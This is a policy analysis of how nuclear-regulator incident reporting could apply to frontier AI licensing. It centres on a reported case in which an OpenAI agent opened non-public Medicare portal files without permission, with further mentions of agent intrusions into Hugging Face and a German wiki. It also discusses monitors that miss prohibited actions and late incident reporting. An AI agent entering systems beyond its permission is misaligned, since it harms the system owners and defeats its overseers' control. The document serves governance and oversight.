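Most of the NRC's reporting duties would work in a frontier AI licence. A developer could call the regulator within hours of an event, explain the cause later and face a heavier penalty for lying than for an honest mistake. The NRC's methods for grading events and its power to stop a plant would work only in part. Its colour grades depend on risk models that nobody has for AI, and suspending a licence cannot recall model weights that other people have copied.

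The table below shows what each feature depends on. Published papers discuss some of these features, but the verdicts are inferences from how the NRC's system works and from public accounts of AI incidents.

| NRC feature | What it depends on | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on lost safeguards, without harm | A list of safeguards and a way to tell when one has failed | Yes, if the licence lists them |
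| A fast call, then a full report | A regulator that answers at any hour | Yes |
| Reporting behaviour that staff do not understand | Equipment that normally behaves as expected | Only as part of following up a reported event |
| Reporting one cause that defeats several safeguards | Safeguards that are otherwise independent | Yes, and it matters more than at a reactor |
| Inspection graded by risk | Tested risk models | The yes-or-no questions would work, but the probability bands would not |
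| Credit for finding one's own problems | A penalty worth avoiding | Yes, with a time limit |
| Separate penalties for silence and falsehood | A clear duty, good records and employees who can speak safely | Yes |
| Emergency orders, separate from revocation | Something the licensee can stop | Yes, for models on the developer's own servers |
| Public reports | Other operators with similar problems | Yes, with a delay for some details |

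### The Medicare portal case

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI found no evidence that this agent had opened patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

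The dates below, in Australian Eastern Standard Time, come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. (still June 18 in the United States) | The agent opens the files |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs of its agents |
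| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies |
| September 24 | The government makes the incident public |

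OpenAI's email came 83 days after the access. The company took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

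### Triggers that do not wait for harm

The incident did not injure anyone, so the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois would probably not have covered it. They would have applied only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

A rule like the NRC's could cover it, because most of the NRC's triggers describe lost safeguards. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses those triggers as an example for AI. It argues that a definition of "incident" should give people a clear procedure for deciding what counts, while still including near misses and precursors. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also judges incident reporting partly by whether it covers near misses.

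A licence would first have to list the safeguards. Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of such comparisons. The regulator should probably approve the list, since a developer that writes its own has a reason to keep it short. Four safeguard functions could replace the NRC's four safety functions:

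- keeping an AI system within the computers and accounts it has permission to use;
- monitoring what it does;
- stopping it;
- protecting the model's weights from theft or alteration.

A trigger modelled on 10 CFR 50.72 could then read as follows. The wording is an illustration, not a government proposal.

| Call due within | Trigger |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | An AI system run by the licensee enters an outside computer system, or opens non-public data there, without the owner's permission |
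| 8 hours | An event or condition could, at the time of discovery, have prevented a safeguard function. A single failed safeguard does not count if an independent one was working and could have done the same job |

Under the draft, an event can be reportable without harm or intent, and the rule applies during training and testing as well as after release. A planned test against a computer the developer owns would not be reportable, much as a planned scram at a reactor is not. The Medicare case would meet the four-hour trigger because the agent opened non-public files without permission.

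The eight-hour trigger is harder to apply. A pump either supplies enough water or it doesn't, but a monitor might catch only 95 percent of prohibited actions. The licence would have to set a pass mark for a regular test of the monitor, or limit the trigger to clear-cut events, such as someone switching the monitor off.

### A fast call, then a full report

OpenAI's explanation for its delay is a good argument for copying the NRC's system of an early call followed by a written report. Without a deadline for a partial report, OpenAI's staff waited until they had a fuller one.

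The regulator also has to be ready to receive the call. OpenAI's email, like the first call from Three Mile Island, did not reach anyone who could act on it immediately. It went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said that staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. An AI regulator would need a duty officer who could reach both the affected organisation and senior officials at any hour.

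The access was over before OpenAI noticed it, so a clock like the one in 50.72 would start at discovery. The table compares this with a clock that starts at the access, using August 12 as the discovery date and adding the American state deadlines:

| Deadline | If the clock started at the access | If the clock started at discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, as in the draft trigger | June 19 | August 12, or early on August 13 |
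| 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois | June 22 | August 15 |
| 15 days, as in California | July 4 | August 27 |
| 60 days, for a full written report | August 18 | October 11 |

OpenAI's September 10 email would have missed all three deadlines for a first report, even if the clock had started at discovery. Under the draft trigger, the email would have been about four weeks late.

A call made on time would still have come up to 54 days after the access. A deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten that delay, and it gives a developer a slight reason not to look for problems. But if the deadline always ran from the event, a developer could miss it before knowing anything was wrong, and might then see little point in reporting.

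A separate duty to look for problems would be better. Reactor licences require regular tests of standby equipment, and an AI licence could require a developer to check its agents' logs every day. This seems feasible for a large developer. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time when it tests them during training, and that it had told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about a later intrusion.

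The call would cost almost nothing compared with searching old records. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents.

### Unexplained behaviour and shared causes

Nuclear plants can manage the NRC's requirement to report behaviour "that is not understood" because a reactor normally behaves much as its designers calculated. AI developers cannot explain in detail most of what a large model does, so a general duty to report unexplained behaviour would cover almost everything it does.

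Developers also disagree about what to disclose, or have not yet decided. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A licence could limit the duty to report unexplained behaviour to the follow-up on a reported event, as 50.72 does. The developer would then have to tell the regulator if it could not explain why an agent had left its permitted systems, or why the monitor had not raised an alarm.

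The common-cause rules are easier to transfer and probably more important for AI. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model and use a closely related model to monitor them, so a single flaw may affect both the agents and the safeguard. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and a fault that appeared once in ten million runs would appear about 100 times in a billion. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, though public accounts do not show how many of those incidents had the same cause.

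In the hypothetical reactor event, engineers ruled out a shared cause by finding the correct part in pump B. A fault in a model's weights is harder to find by inspection. An AI regulator should therefore assume that systems with the same model, monitor or training environment share a fault until tests suggest otherwise. The full report should identify all three, as an LER gives a pump's maker and model.

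### Deciding which reports need an inspection

AI has no accepted equivalent of conditional core damage probability, so nobody can calculate the chance that an agent's intrusion would have ended in a catastrophe. An AI regulator that adopted the NRC's probability bands or its four colours would have to guess which band or colour to assign.

The NRC's yes-or-no questions do not need a risk model. An AI regulator could ask whether:

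- the developer lost a safeguard function;
- several safeguards failed together;
- the same kind of event had happened before;
- the cause was still unknown;
- other developers might have the same problem.

It could send inspectors whenever two answers were "yes". The cut-off is arbitrary, but staff could apply it on the day of the call and record their reasons for any exception. The NRC uses a common risk scale to compare very different events. The questions would be less useful for that, for example in comparing a theft of weights with an agent's intrusion.

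### Rewards for reporting and penalties for silence

Giving licensees credit for finding their own problems probably matters more in AI than at nuclear reactors, because outsiders are less likely to find problems in AI. Australian government systems did not detect the Medicare intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

Aviation encourages reporting more strongly than the NRC does with its reduced fines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator and that some transport reporting systems give limited immunity from enforcement. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should follow aviation by separating AI incident reports from liability and setting up independent investigators.

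Australia may adopt a milder version. Companies that report on time will probably get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. A rule that gave full credit for finding a problem, without requiring timely reporting, would have rewarded OpenAI, which found the Medicare intrusion itself but then waited four weeks to tell anyone.

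The Australian government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It would apply when a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A developer that feared prosecution might delay its first call to the regulator until it had consulted its lawyers. The law could bar prosecutors from using that call as evidence but let them use logs and other records.

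The NRC's separate penalties for failing to report and for giving false information would need little change to work in an AI licence. An inspector would have to establish when staff knew about an event, what they told the regulator and whether it was true, without having to estimate how dangerous the model was. The developer would have to keep its logs, and the system would work better if employees could speak safely. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules.

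### Orders to stop

An AI developer can carry out an emergency shutdown order more easily than a reactor owner in one respect, because a reactor still needs cooling after a scram, while a model on the developer's own servers can be turned off with no further work. The order could still harm customers who rely on the model, so the regulator would have to weigh that harm, much as the NRC considers a shutdown's effect on the power grid.

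The regulator could also halt only part of a developer's work, such as a training run, tests with internet access, internal use, a new release or service to customers. After an incident like the Medicare one, a narrow order could stop agents in tests from reaching outside systems while leaving ChatGPT running. Revoking a licence could remain a slower process, with notice and a hearing, for developers the regulator no longer trusts.

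The legal power to restrict or halt a model's deployment is often missing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain lacks it, and the European Commission's powers extend only to the EU market.

### Publishing the reports

AI developers could use public reports the way plant owners use LERs, though they would check for similar behaviour instead of similar equipment. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July 2026, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar intrusions into Australian government websites. KBC reports that it found none. Anthropic could run that search because the Hugging Face incident was public.

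Officials have disclosed less about other cases. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about agents that hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived, according to Fortune (2026). Australia published the recommendations of its review into the Medicare incident but not the findings. Most of the detailed timeline became public only because a senator asked for the documents.

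A regulator could publish the date, the developer and the type of safeguard that failed within a few days, and add the technical details after someone has fixed the weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also treats published official records of specific incidents as a sign of a working system.

### What the NRC has that an AI regulator would lack

**Agreed operating limits.** AI developers have no equivalent of the approved limits in a reactor's technical specifications. The first gap on the British committee's list is that harms and risk thresholds are undefined. Without agreed limits, a licence could not require an automatic halt when a risk became too high, and inspectors would struggle to grade many violations.

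Wasil proposes "affirmative safety" as a substitute, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. This puts the burden on developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, but somebody still has to measure those risks. Limits on conduct are more practical for now. For example, a licence could prohibit agents from using the internet while their monitor is off, and an inspector could check compliance from a log.

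**Resident inspectors.** A regulator without on-site inspectors depends almost entirely on developers to tell it about anything that stays inside the company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, included independent evaluators, testing and auditing in his November 2026 principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models and to penalise companies that refuse independent checks.

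An evaluator who tests a finished model can only partly substitute for a resident inspector, who also sees daily work. Government staff with standing access to the developer's agent logs and alarms would be a closer equivalent. Finding enough qualified people may be difficult. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where they were in the government's plan.

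**Comparable designs.** The NRC's warnings to other plants are useful because many plants share the same equipment. AI developers keep much of their design secret and replace their models often, so a report about one model may be little help in understanding the next. Reports can still help when developers use similar monitors or see similar behaviour, as Anthropic's search shows. But statistics from old models would be a poor basis for predicting how often new ones will fail.

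Regulators can keep a nuclear plant shut, but suspending an AI developer's licence would not affect copies of its model that others had already downloaded or stolen. The British committee warned that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are difficult to control after release.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* leaves open-weight models outside its proposal but suggests that companies hosting them might have to report incidents. A regulator could also order those hosts to stop running a dangerous model. Neither measure would reach someone running a copy on private computers, so effective controls on those copies have to be applied before release. The British committee calls for stronger safeguards at that stage. A licence could require separate permission to publish a model's weights, even if the developer already has permission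 to train it.

### Example: from the Medicare report to a licence review

Suppose OpenAI had needed a licence with the draft trigger and NRC-style enforcement. The steps below are inferences from the NRC's rules:

1. **Call.** OpenAI telephones the regulator by early on August 13. The duty officer contacts Services Australia the same day, so the agency can begin repairs about four weeks earlier than it did.
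2. **Screening.** Two safeguard functions appear to have failed, because the agent left its permitted systems and the monitoring did not reveal this for up to 54 days. The regulator sends inspectors without estimating a probability.
3. **Inspection.** The inspectors secure the logs, establish when staff first noticed the access and look for similar cases. They would probably find a pattern, since OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.
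4. **Full report.** OpenAI explains the cause and its corrective action by October 11.

The report actually came on September 10, so the late call would also be a violation. Under the NRC's approach, it would probably be level III if the regulator would have opened a substantial inquiry and the delay was an honest mistake. It could rise to level II if staff knew the deadline and let it pass while they gathered facts.

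At the NRC's 2026 rates, the base fine for a level III violation would be $186,120. If the regulator charged that amount for each of 28 days, the total would be about $5.2 million, or roughly ten days of OpenAI's spending on its review of past incidents. The public evidence does not show that OpenAI gave the government false information, so on that evidence the company would not owe a separate penalty for doing so.

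OpenAI would probably keep its licence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the incident minor, and OpenAI reported it without being forced to. The pattern of intrusions would give the regulator a stronger reason to review the licence than this incident would. The regulator could ask OpenAI to agree to keep agents off the internet during tests until inspectors had checked the new monitoring, and issue an order if the company refused. Revocation would be a serious possibility only if managers had hidden other incidents or could not keep their agents under control.

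In reality, no such licence existed. On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the Medicare incident.

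### The case for the nuclear model

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to frontier AI among the industries it examines, citing the potential for catastrophe and the need to settle liability in advance.

The best argument for copying the reporting rules is that AI and nuclear companies, however different their technologies, usually learn of a problem before the regulator does and may lose money by disclosing it. Serious accidents in both industries are also too rare to teach a regulator much, so it has to learn from smaller failures. In the Medicare case, for example, OpenAI knew about the intrusion at least four weeks before the Australian government did, and the incident revealed a failed safeguard without causing much damage.

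Experience with voluntary reporting also supports a legal duty to report. The NRC found after Three Mile Island that asking plants to call promptly was not enough. OpenAI had to create its own standard for telling governments about its agents, and Kwon said the company would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

A reporting rule could also help produce the failure data and operating limits that AI regulation lacks. An AI regulator could start with simple reporting triggers, count how often each safeguard fails, and use the results to set its first operating limits. This is an inference, and it is weaker if models change so quickly that old failure rates no longer apply.

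### The case against it

The strongest objection is that the NRC's reports are useful because engineers already understand nuclear plants well. They can interpret an LER about a failed pump because they know what the pump does, how long the plant can run without it and what else could cool the core. An AI regulator might receive hundreds of reports about failed monitors and agents that strayed from their tasks without being able to tell which were dangerous, in which case a licence would reassure the public without making the models safer.

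Davis-Besse strengthens this objection. The NRC had operating limits, risk models and resident inspectors, and still did not recognise years of corrosion. AI companies and their regulators understand AI systems less well than the NRC understands reactors, so they may miss more problems.

Critics have also objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Kapoor argues that AI lacks the central control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events that nuclear weapons involve. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that its comparison is with civilian power plants. That answers only part of the objection, because a power plant also has physical constraints and, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied as a file. The paper warns against "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures", which is a danger if a licence mainly tests whether developers complete forms on time.

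Aviation may be a better model for learning from incidents, since it has confidential reporting and independent investigators. But no existing system fits frontier AI completely. *Beyond Training* cites Vermeer's conclusion that past approaches to nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer only partial lessons.

These objections are convincing against a licence that claims to certify a model as safe, or that relies on suspension to contain weights already in circulation, but they are much weaker against a duty to report events within hours. Services Australia, for example, could repair its portal without a risk model once it knew that someone had got in.
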